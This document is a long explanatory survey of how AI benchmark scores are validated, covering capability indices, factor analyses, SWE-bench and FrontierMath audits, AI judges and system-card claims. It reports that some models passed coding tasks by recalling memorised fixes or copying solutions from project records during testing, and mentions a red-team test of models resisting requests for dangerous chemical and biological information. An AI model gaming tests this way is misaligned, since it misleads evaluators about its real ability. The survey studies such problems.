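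More recent work has tried to separate the abilities that contribute to a single score. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and evaluators often translate it to test models in other languages. A score on the Swedish translation could reflect general knowledge, command of Swedish, or both. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared translated MMLU with benchmarks written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models and seven pairs of tests. They tested whether the translated score helped predict the native one after controlling for model size and performance on a separate reading test in the language.

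The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation (95% interval 3.8% to 25.3%) in Skolprov, a set of questions from Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams. It did not significantly improve the prediction for SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events. Across the seven pairs, the benefit was robust in four, marginal in two and absent in one. SwedishFacts is also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so its local content or its format could explain the result. Still, size, language proficiency and academic knowledge all seem to contribute to the same MMLU score, and the mixture that predicts an entrance exam well does not predict local knowledge. A general factor computed from leaderboard scores summarises many such mixtures.

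### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, reduces a model's results on many benchmarks to one number. It applies the logic of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Fitting all the scores together lets evaluators compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. This is useful because evaluators tend to drop a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right.

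The scale is a convention, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the expected scores. The index therefore has no natural zero, and a model with twice the index of another is not twice as capable. Jo and Wilson say in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that in item response methods generally, ability is a quantity that the statistical model defines. It is not the average score, and two systems with the same accuracy can get different abilities if they fail on different items.

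The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe each model. If it isn't, the index depends on the mix of tasks, as in the algebra and geometry example, and changing the mix can even change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model scores 73% on mathematics benchmarks and 27% on coding benchmarks, a second scores 50% on both, and all the benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope. The first model gets the higher index if three out of four benchmarks are about mathematics, and the second does if three out of four are about coding.

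Such an index can summarize well how models perform on a collection of benchmarks, and it can help predict a missing score on a similar benchmark. Neither use requires the index to measure a single capability inside the model. A rise in the index over time shows that newer models do better on the collection, whether because they are larger, were trained on better data, or had more practice on similar tasks.

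### What factor models and scaling laws each leave out

If researchers can mistake the effect of a language model's size for a capability, an obvious remedy is to include size in the statistical model. Ryan Othniel Kearns does this in his University of Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, by combining factor analysis with scaling laws, which predict a language model's performance from its size.

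The number of parameters in a language model (the adjustable numbers inside it) strongly predicts its scores on nearly every test. If a factor analysis leaves this number out, the resulting "general ability" may only reflect model size. Factor analysis was developed to study people, who have no known design setting that predicts their scores this way.

Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, have the opposite weakness. They estimate capabilities with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most between models. In a study of 77 models and seven benchmarks, three such sums captured 96.7% of the variation. But this method has no error term, so if many models fail a benchmark because of its unusual answer format, the resulting differences go into the capability estimates. Factor analysis can assign them to that benchmark's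 error instead.

Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps the error term and adds size:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error specific to the task

The remainder lets two models of equal size differ in capability. The transformation is needed because scores can't fall far below the guessing rate or rise above 100%. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, the transformed score is log[(score − c)/(1 − score)], where c is the score that guessing would give. On a task with two options, 75% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.39 and 99% becomes 3.89, so the step from 90% to 99% is larger on the transformed scale than the step from 75% to 90%.

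Kearns used results for 4,395 models from the second version of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025. The models ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters. He analysed 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between scores on pairs of tasks was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that could be predicted from model size, the average was still 0.48.

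Model size therefore seems to explain some of the general pattern but leave most of it unexplained. We can't tell from Kearns's sample what produces the rest. It could be a general capability, but it could also be the amount or quality of training data, which parameter count tracks poorly and which could raise all 19 scores.

### Did adding size remove the general factor?

Kearns fitted four versions of a five-factor model, with and without the transformation and with and without size. The table gives the RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit. Psychologists regard values up to 0.10 as acceptable and up to 0.06 as excellent. The table also gives the share of the explained variation due to each of the largest factors.

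| Scores | Size included? | RMSEA | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | not reported |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

One factor dominated when the analysis used raw scores and left out the size of the AI models. In the full structured model, three substantial factors replaced it. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, and that the one Ilić and Gignac found was probably an illusion too. His results don't support so strong a conclusion, because the dominant factor also split up when he transformed the scores without including size, and adding size then changed almost nothing. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor.

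The size of the largest factor is also weak evidence about how many capabilities there are, because it depends on the choice of rotation. With five factors and 19 tasks, the plain factor model contains 124 adjustable numbers, but the data can determine only 104 of them, so researchers have to set the other 20 by convention. As in the example of the four benchmarks, a different convention can change a factor's share from 74% to 50% without changing the fit.

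The evidence for including size comes from two criteria, AIC and BIC, which measure how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better. For the transformed scores, adding size reduced BIC from 222,703 to 219,439, a large improvement. But adding any information that helps predict the scores would tend to reduce BIC, whatever the factors mean. RMSEA, another measure of fit, became slightly worse, perhaps because the structured model lets size affect a task only through the five factors.

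Kearns also tested whether his capability estimates could predict results on a new task. He left out one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then modeled how the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task depended on those capabilities, and used that relationship to predict the highest 20%. The table shows the average squared error on the transformed scale, with and without one unusually difficult case, "temporal sequences", a task about people's schedules.

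| Method | All 19 tasks | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model had a lower error than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637 from a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Comparing the errors task by task, which is more appropriate here, gives about 0.18. About 70% of the total difference comes from one task, temporal sequences.

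The comparison with size is more convincing, because the structured model and observational scaling laws both predict better than size alone on all 19 tasks. Scores on other tasks therefore contain information about a model that its parameter count does not. People expect a capability to carry over from known tasks to new ones in this way, though that is only part of what they expect.

Identifying these capabilities is harder. Kearns describes his largest factor as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning steps and a feel for meaning, and the third as multi-step reasoning while tracking changes. He chose these descriptions after seeing the loadings. The three factors also begin to rise at successively larger model sizes, so they may sort the tasks by difficulty instead of by skill. An evaluator could test this with very easy tracking problems and very hard counting problems. If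 the factors are skills, the easy tracking problems should still load on the same factor as the other tracking problems.

Kearns acknowledges that his analysis is exploratory and can't establish causes, and that all the tasks are multiple-choice. The omitted tasks come from the same benchmark as the others, so even a clear success would not have shown that the estimates apply to open-ended work.

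### Starting from a theory of capability

Researchers using factor analysis start with benchmark scores and use them to identify possible capabilities. Jo and Wilson instead want evaluators to start by stating what they mean by a capability and how it leads to right and wrong answers, and then to infer the capability from the answers.

One option is a skill model, in which an evaluator lists the skills that each question requires. The question 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Suppose a model with the required skills answers incorrectly 5% of the time, and one without them guesses correctly 25% of the time. If the question requires both skills, a model that can only add has a 25% chance of success. If either skill were enough, its chance would be 95%. A wrong answer is therefore evidence that the model lacks at least one of the skills under the first assumption, but that it lacks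 both under the second.

Jo and Wilson compared several theories on seven small open models and eight language tasks. In one skill model, poor results at recommending films lowered the estimate of a model's social reasoning. When another skill model added world knowledge as a separate skill, the same results mostly lowered the estimate of world knowledge instead, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. More answers of the same kind would not settle which estimate was right. Giving the models the relevant facts about the films might settle it, because those facts should help a model that lacks only the knowledge.

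Theories of human testing usually treat errors as random, but a change of wording can shift a language model's results in a consistent direction. Jo and Wilson's experiment also examined this effect, testing each question in its original wording and in 20 rewordings. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction of the difference varied between models. On questions about causation, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 4 billion in the original wording, but the order reversed on the rewordings. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the shifts on film recommendations ranged from 0 to about 8 points.

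Averaging over rewordings narrowed the error bars, but the estimate can still be wrong. Jo and Wilson define a model's capability on a question as its average success over all the natural ways of asking it, and nobody can sample from that collection directly. Suppose the true average is 70%, but the evaluator's rewordings all resemble exam questions, on which the model averages 78%. Increasing the number of rewordings from 20 to 2,000 will then bring the estimate closer to 78%. Jo and Wilson prove that the estimate improves if the rewordings are closer to natural usage than the original benchmark was, but the evaluator has to show separately that they are.

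They don't claim that any one theory is correct. They recommend that evaluators report their assumptions and check whether the conclusions hold under other plausible ones. This check shows which conclusions depend on the choice of theory, but it doesn't identify the capability.

### Do tests measure the same thing in people and models?

Every method so far treats a benchmark as working in the same way for all the systems that take it. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with X for the answers, ξ for the trait and g for the group:

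F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

In a simple factor model, each answer is an intercept plus a loading times the trait, plus error. Researchers estimate the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and compare them. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only equal loadings, which is not enough for comparing average scores. For example, if models have seen a question in training, its intercept may be higher for them, and they will then outscore people with the same level of the trait.

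In a personality test discussed by Sühr and colleagues, people rate how strongly they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, a statement meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained 6% of the variation.

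They conclude that the statement can't measure GPT-4's personality, either because it works differently for language models or because language models have no such trait. They partly acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that differences between 100 runs of one model may be mostly chance and differ in kind from differences between 470 people. They report that varying the persona also failed to produce invariance. A closer parallel would compare many distinct models, but nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be, and many of the roughly 4,500 on the OpenLLM Leaderboard derive from a few originals.

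They argue more broadly that a human test is calibrated on a particular population. They compare giving one to a language model to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. Similar average scores are weak evidence that a model and humans share a trait. Personality tests word some statements in reverse, so a model that always answers 4 on a five-point scale is scored 2 on the reversed statements. If half the statements are reversed, the model averages 3, which is close to many human averages.

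Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If an evaluator averages over all questions, a 10-point gain on law offsets a 58-point loss on chemistry. Extra training on law would therefore raise a model's score, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that it raises the model's general intelligence. The Epoch Capabilities Index faces the same problem, because it gives each benchmark one difficulty for all models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) extends the invariance requirement to languages and deployment settings, and warns that a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

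There are still reasons to start from human theory. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) argues that direct comparison with human ability helps researchers understand models' practical limits and track their progress, even if models develop capabilities of their own. Freiesleben's reason, that readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense, also applies. Sühr and colleagues accept part of this, saying that anyone who claims to measure "machine intelligence" needs evidence that it relates to other things as human intelligence does.

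Theories of human ability are most useful here as hypotheses that can turn out to be wrong. Ilić and Gignac could discover that the human division of abilities did not fit their 591 models only because they had first assigned the tasks to human abilities. Checking invariance, or whether the questions relate to the trait in the same way in people and models, likewise requires giving both the same test. The mistake that Sühr and colleagues describe is comparing the scores without first checking this.

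## How do AI evaluations fare when their validity is checked?

In the last few years, researchers have checked what the scores in published AI evaluations mean. They have studied the papers that introduce benchmarks, had engineers inspect individual items, compared AI judges with human experts, and asked software maintainers whether they would accept code that had passed the tests. Most of these checks found errors that repeat on every run, so error bars don't show them. Some scores held up well, though more often as rankings than as absolute levels.

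### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. They narrowed these down to the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts answered a set of questions about each paper.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
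| Gave a contested definition (share of those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Took items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Took items from human exams and other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |

The reviewers called a definition contested if the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". The two shares for borrowed items overlap because most benchmarks drew on several sources. Elsewhere the paper gives 38.2% as the share that reused either benchmarks or exams, so the extent of reuse is unclear. Borrowed items are more likely to be in a model's training data, and their original designers may have meant to measure a different construct.

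These figures suggest that benchmark designers addressed validity more often than precision. More than half offered some evidence of validity, though sometimes this was only a suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than one in six did anything to show how precise their scores were.

A review of papers can show whether benchmark designers argued for validity, but not whether their benchmarks are valid. A benchmark may work well without such an argument, or have bad items despite a careful one. The review's coding was also imprecise. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including some of the most influential.

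### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real repairs to open-source software. The model gets the code as it was before the repair and a description of the problem, which it has to fix. A script then runs tests that the model has not seen, some to check whether the problem is fixed and others to check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers for each, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

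The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

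In 49 of these, the tests were too strict. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and the tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for changes that were not in the description. In one, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one.

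The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated for the same benchmark. There may be more among the 362 tasks that the engineers didn't audit.

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without knowing the hidden requirements, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. A score of 80.9% on 500 independent tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. More runs would reduce the part of that error that comes from chance in the model's answers, but they wouldn't change the 83.6% maximum.

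The same faults mattered less when models were weaker. A model that passes 30% of the tasks fails 350 of them, and the 82 faulty tasks can account for at most 23% of those failures. A model that passes 80.9% fails about 96, and the faulty tasks could account for up to 85% of those. This may be why OpenAI considers the benchmark a strong signal of progress early on but useless for the latest models.

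Repeated runs helped the engineers find the faults. The average score could not have shown them which tasks to check, but running each task 64 times gave them a list of 138 suspect tasks. They could not tell from the runs whether a task was faulty or just hard, so they had to read the tasks, and they found no serious fault in about 40% of the 138.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

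A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures are higher partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass. Without the tasks for which this was the main fault, its figures would be about 23% and 25%.

Strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, so the average may hide both effects. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main fault in only about 30 of the broken tasks. The model must therefore have passed some tasks despite unstated requirements or misleading instructions, either by guessing what the tests required or by already knowing the answer.

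Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath consists of original problems that usually take a specialist hours to solve. Expert mathematicians had checked the problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a corrected version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of them. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

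*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The study found flawed tasks in seven of the benchmarks and flawed scoring in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. That score would be highly reliable, since an agent that never acts gets the same result every time.

### Skill or familiarity?

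A faulty task can reveal that a model has seen the answer. If the tests check for something the description leaves out, a skilled programmer will usually fail, but someone who remembers the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail that appears in the published release notes.

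On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Familiarity may not explain all 31, because a model can sometimes guess a name from the conventions of the surrounding code.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have given some of them away, so OpenAI used another AI judge to check for this. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

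A model may also look up an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Evaluators can prevent this by removing those records from the test environment, but a model could still reproduce a memorized solution.

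Writing new test items or altering old ones is a more direct way to separate skill from familiarity. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark. The drop was probably a sign of contamination, meaning that the training data included test items or close variants. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), gives the example of a model that does well on primary-school problems but fails when the numbers or wording change slightly.

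A drop in the score can have causes other than memorisation. The new problems may be harder, which evaluators can check by giving both sets to people who have seen neither. Rewording alone can also shift scores, and in Jo and Wilson's experiment it helped some models and hurt others. If familiarity with the original questions were the only cause, the models should have done better on the originals. A drop after a single rewording is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, while a consistent drop across many alterations is much stronger evidence.

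Altering a benchmark's items can also fail to reveal that methods have been fitted to it indirectly. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to improve on a popular benchmark, they gradually settle on methods that suit it, even if they never train on its items. A model built with those methods might do just as well after an evaluator changes the numbers in a mathematics problem, because the methods still suit that kind of problem. The evaluator would need a different kind of mathematics problem to find the limits of the model's skill.

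### Judges that agree on the wrong question

Evaluators who use a language model to judge open-ended answers often check the model by measuring how well several judges agree or how consistently one judge repeats its verdicts. A case from 2026 shows that these checks can reveal little.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examines an earlier experiment and withdraws its conclusion. Three AI agents planned a trip together, with one writing the itinerary, one handling the bookings and one giving advice on matters such as weather. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent saw everything the other two wrote. An AI judge compared the outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that an output contradicted. It flagged 28.9% of the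 facts without messages and 55.4% with them, which seemed to show that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates.

But an agent has caught the error if it points out that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona. The judge still flagged this as a contradiction, because it was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. Rodrigues therefore had three judges from different companies read 1,832 saved outputs and decide whether an agent asserted a wrong value itself or only reported it as someone else's claim. The table shows how much each rate changed when the agents could see each other's outputs, and how well the judges agreed beyond chance.

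| What the judges counted | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of a wrong value | +20.0 | +15.2 to +24.7 | 0.78 |
| Wrong values an agent asserted itself | −2.1 | −4.6 to +0.4 | 0.76 |

The judges reproduced most of the original effect when they counted mentions, but the effect vanished when they counted assertions. They agreed about equally well on both questions, so their agreement could not have shown which question fitted the claim. More trials could not have shown this either, because they would only have narrowed the interval around +20.

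The two teammates' reports of errors explain the size of the false effect. The wrong destination also made the airport wrong, so two of the six facts were affected, and the teammates wrote five eighths of the judged outputs. If they merely reported both errors in every output, the rate of mentions would rise by 2/6 × 5/8, or 20.8 percentage points. Their reports on these two facts added 20.4 points. For the wrong destination, a majority of the judges classed 49 of the teammates' 50 outputs as reports and none as assertions.

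No human has yet checked the new labels, and the comparison used only ten trials with shared messages. In later trials, the rate of assertions fell by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree, but rose by 1.6 points if one was enough. Still, counting mentions clearly exaggerated the effect in the original outputs by a large amount.

Judges can also have a bias that is the same for every system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* analysed 350,000 verdicts and found that asking a judge to choose between two answers gave much more reliable comparisons than asking it to score each answer separately. With unlimited items, the reliability for a single judge would reach 0.986. Yet a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. If a benchmark always showed a new system's answer first, and there were no ties, the system would win about 54% of comparisons against an equally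 good rival. In 53 published comparisons, the median claimed improvement was only about 7 points. Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes this advantage, but adding items does not.

The same study almost produced a false finding. For 99.8% of its repeated requests, the service that relayed them to the judges initially returned an exact copy of a stored earlier reply. Counting these copies as new replies would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

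Comparing an AI judge with human experts is a better check, because the experts can be right where the judge is wrong. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of chemical and biological risks. The judge scored how well models resisted attempts to obtain dangerous information, and how usable the information was when they gave it. Three experts agreed closely with each other. The judge's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for usability, but its scores were higher than the experts' by an average of 23.8 points for resistance and 18.4 for usability, on a 100-point scale.

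If a regulator set a usability limit of 50, an answer that the experts scored at 40 would typically get about 58 from the judge. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Subtracting the average gap would correct the scores only if the gap were similar for every model.

Researchers often don't report enough for readers to check even whether raters agree, which is simpler than checking validity. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The papers were hand-picked to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Agreement also doesn't always show that an evaluation is valid, because raters can agree about a distorted input. In one study that Caban cites, language models played the customers in a shop, and the agents' success rates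 differed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customers. Raters could agree about every conversation without noticing that real customers behave differently.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The most useful check is often to compare scores with the outcome that people care about. In coding, one such outcome is whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software, would accept a model's work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

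*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a daily.dev summary, reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers rejected some changes because they were badly written, and others because they broke other parts of the software or did not solve the problem. Because maintainers sometimes disagree about what good code is, METR also had them review human-written changes and adjusted for how often they rejected those. After this adjustment, the AI systems did about half as well as the benchmark suggested, so a score of 60% would correspond to about 30% by the maintainers' standard.

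METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study measured only first drafts, from models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected normally gets comments and tries again. A model that can fix its code after one comment may be nearly as useful as one that gets it right the first time, but neither the benchmark nor the study tested whether the models could do this.

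Together, METR's study and OpenAI's audits show that the tests failed some correct code and passed some code that maintainers would reject. These errors could in principle cancel out, leaving the average score about right even if the tests misgraded many individual tasks. That might be enough to estimate a model's overall success rate, but it would not be enough to decide which kinds of task to give the model.

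Medical benchmarks need the same sort of comparison. Many use questions from licensing exams, and people may mistake a high score for a doctor's expertise. The Oxford Internet Institute points out that passing an exam is only a small part of what doctors do. Alaa and colleagues argued in 2025 that medical benchmarks should prioritize construct validity. To support a claim about clinical skill, evaluators would have to test whether models with higher exam scores also do better with real patients' records, where the relevant facts may be missing or contradictory.

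### Self-descriptions and behaviour

The largest mismatch between reliability and validity comes from a study of traits, such as caution and wordiness, rather than capabilities. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes the very reliable questionnaire for language models mentioned earlier. The models answered 300 questions about their own tendencies, 30 times each. They also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of these replies for the same traits.

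On average, models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Imprecise ratings can't explain a correlation this low, because their reliability of 0.31 to 0.62 would have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, yet their ratings of it had a slightly negative correlation with the models' self-descriptions (−0.14). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less cautious than the average model, but people rated it slightly more cautious than average.

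For one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings from a panel of AI judges and 0.18 with human ratings. With 25 models, this difference could be partly due to chance. If it is real, a researcher who validated the questionnaire only against AI judges would have been satisfied with it.

These results don't show that capability tests are equally poor. A model that solves an equation has done some mathematics, whatever explains its success, but it can call itself cautious without acting cautiously.

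### Scores that held up

Some scores did predict things outside the test. In the same study, self-described wordiness correlated 0.40 with human ratings, or about 0.71 after correction for measurement error. The interval was wide and included zero, but other analyses also suggested a real relation. The AI judges' ratings of behaviour correlated 0.51 on average with people's ratings, so they were informative about how the models behave.

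The translated MMLU scores that Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues studied helped to predict results on Swedish exams. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, despite probable contamination, but they are doubtful about using it to measure logical reasoning.

Rankings can survive errors that make the scores wrong. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcement. This is plausible because a wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem by the same amount. A company choosing the better of two models could have relied on the old scores, unless the two were close. But anyone using them to judge how much research mathematics AI could already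 do would have underestimated it.

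## How far can a claim go beyond the test behind it?

People can use FrontierMath scores to choose between two models or to judge how much research mathematics AI can do. The second use goes much further beyond the test. Michael Kane's account of validity gives a way to work out how far a claim goes beyond a test and what evidence is needed to get from one to the other.

### From answers to a decision

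Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats the use of a score as an argument with several inferences, each of which needs its own support. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain his four inferences for people who test doctors and nurses. Here they are for the school that wants a model to check homework:

| Inference | What the school assumes | Evidence that would support it |
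|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Each mark shows whether the answer was right | Checks of the answer key and the marking script |
| Generalisation | The score reflects performance on other problems of the same kind | A good sample of problems, enough of them, high reliability |
| Extrapolation | Performance on the test reflects performance on real homework | A trial on real homework |
| Decision | That performance is good enough to let the model check homework | Effects on pupils, compared with the alternatives |

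Greater precision mainly supports generalisation. It can also help with scoring, as when OpenAI's engineers used repeated runs to identify coding tasks to inspect for faults. But it doesn't support the last two inferences. Cook and Hatala warn that plenty of evidence for reliability doesn't remove the need for other kinds of evidence. A claim about benchmark accuracy needs only the scoring inference, and a claim about generalized accuracy also needs generalisation, but most claims that people care about need more than these two.

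(The word "generalisation" can cause confusion here. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that in Kane's framework it concerns whether a result would hold in other versions of the test, while machine-learning researchers usually mean a model's ability to cope with new cases.)

Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose the school is 95% confident in the scoring, 90% in the generalisation, 60% in the extrapolation and 70% in the decision, and that these doubts are independent. Its confidence in the whole argument is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 36%. Unlimited test problems could raise confidence in the generalisation to 100%, which would raise the total to 40%. A homework trial that raised confidence in the extrapolation to 80% would instead raise the total to 48%. Cook and Hatala therefore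 advise testers to list their assumptions before collecting evidence and to start with the most doubtful ones.

Researchers who apply this framework to AI sometimes have evidence only for the early inferences. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, sets out all four inferences but reports evidence only for parts of scoring and generalisation. It does not test whether agents with higher ratings fail less often, leaving that to a later study.

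### A claim from a system card

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model and the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release. Anthropic had judged Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, to be very low. The card also states that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

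The scoring inference is that the marks on each test show what the two models did. The generalisation inference is that the gaps between them would remain on more items of the same kinds. Testing on more items helps to check the generalisation inference, because a small lead for either model could be luck.

A claim about "overall" capability extrapolates from a set of tests, and it depends on which skills the evaluators included and how much weight they gave each one. Suppose a new model scores 5 points below an older one on nine tests and 10 points above it on a tenth. If every test counts equally, the new model scores 3.5 points lower on average, so it is not more capable overall. But if the tenth test is about breaking into computer systems, the new model may be more dangerous. Measuring the average more precisely would not reveal this, but reporting a precise score for each test would.

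The decision inference, which leads to a conclusion about risk, requires that the earlier assessment of Fable 5 was correct and that the comparison covers the capabilities that assessment depended on. Anthropic also examined the alignment of the newer model, Opus 5, rather than relying on capability alone, but an error in the assessment of Fable 5 could still carry over to Opus 5.

Anthropic made similar comparisons in its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Such comparisons are useful because, like the FrontierMath rankings, they can hold even when faults affect both scores. But they don't show how dangerous the older model is.

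### Sound studies that do not join up

An argument can fail even when each of its inferences has good evidence, because the inferences are about different things. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an example from law. A model does well on a benchmark of legal questions. A company builds a research tool from the model, lawyers review the tool's work, and a firm decides that the result is reliable enough for clients. The benchmark tests only the model's answers, not the tool, the reviewed work or the consequences for clients.

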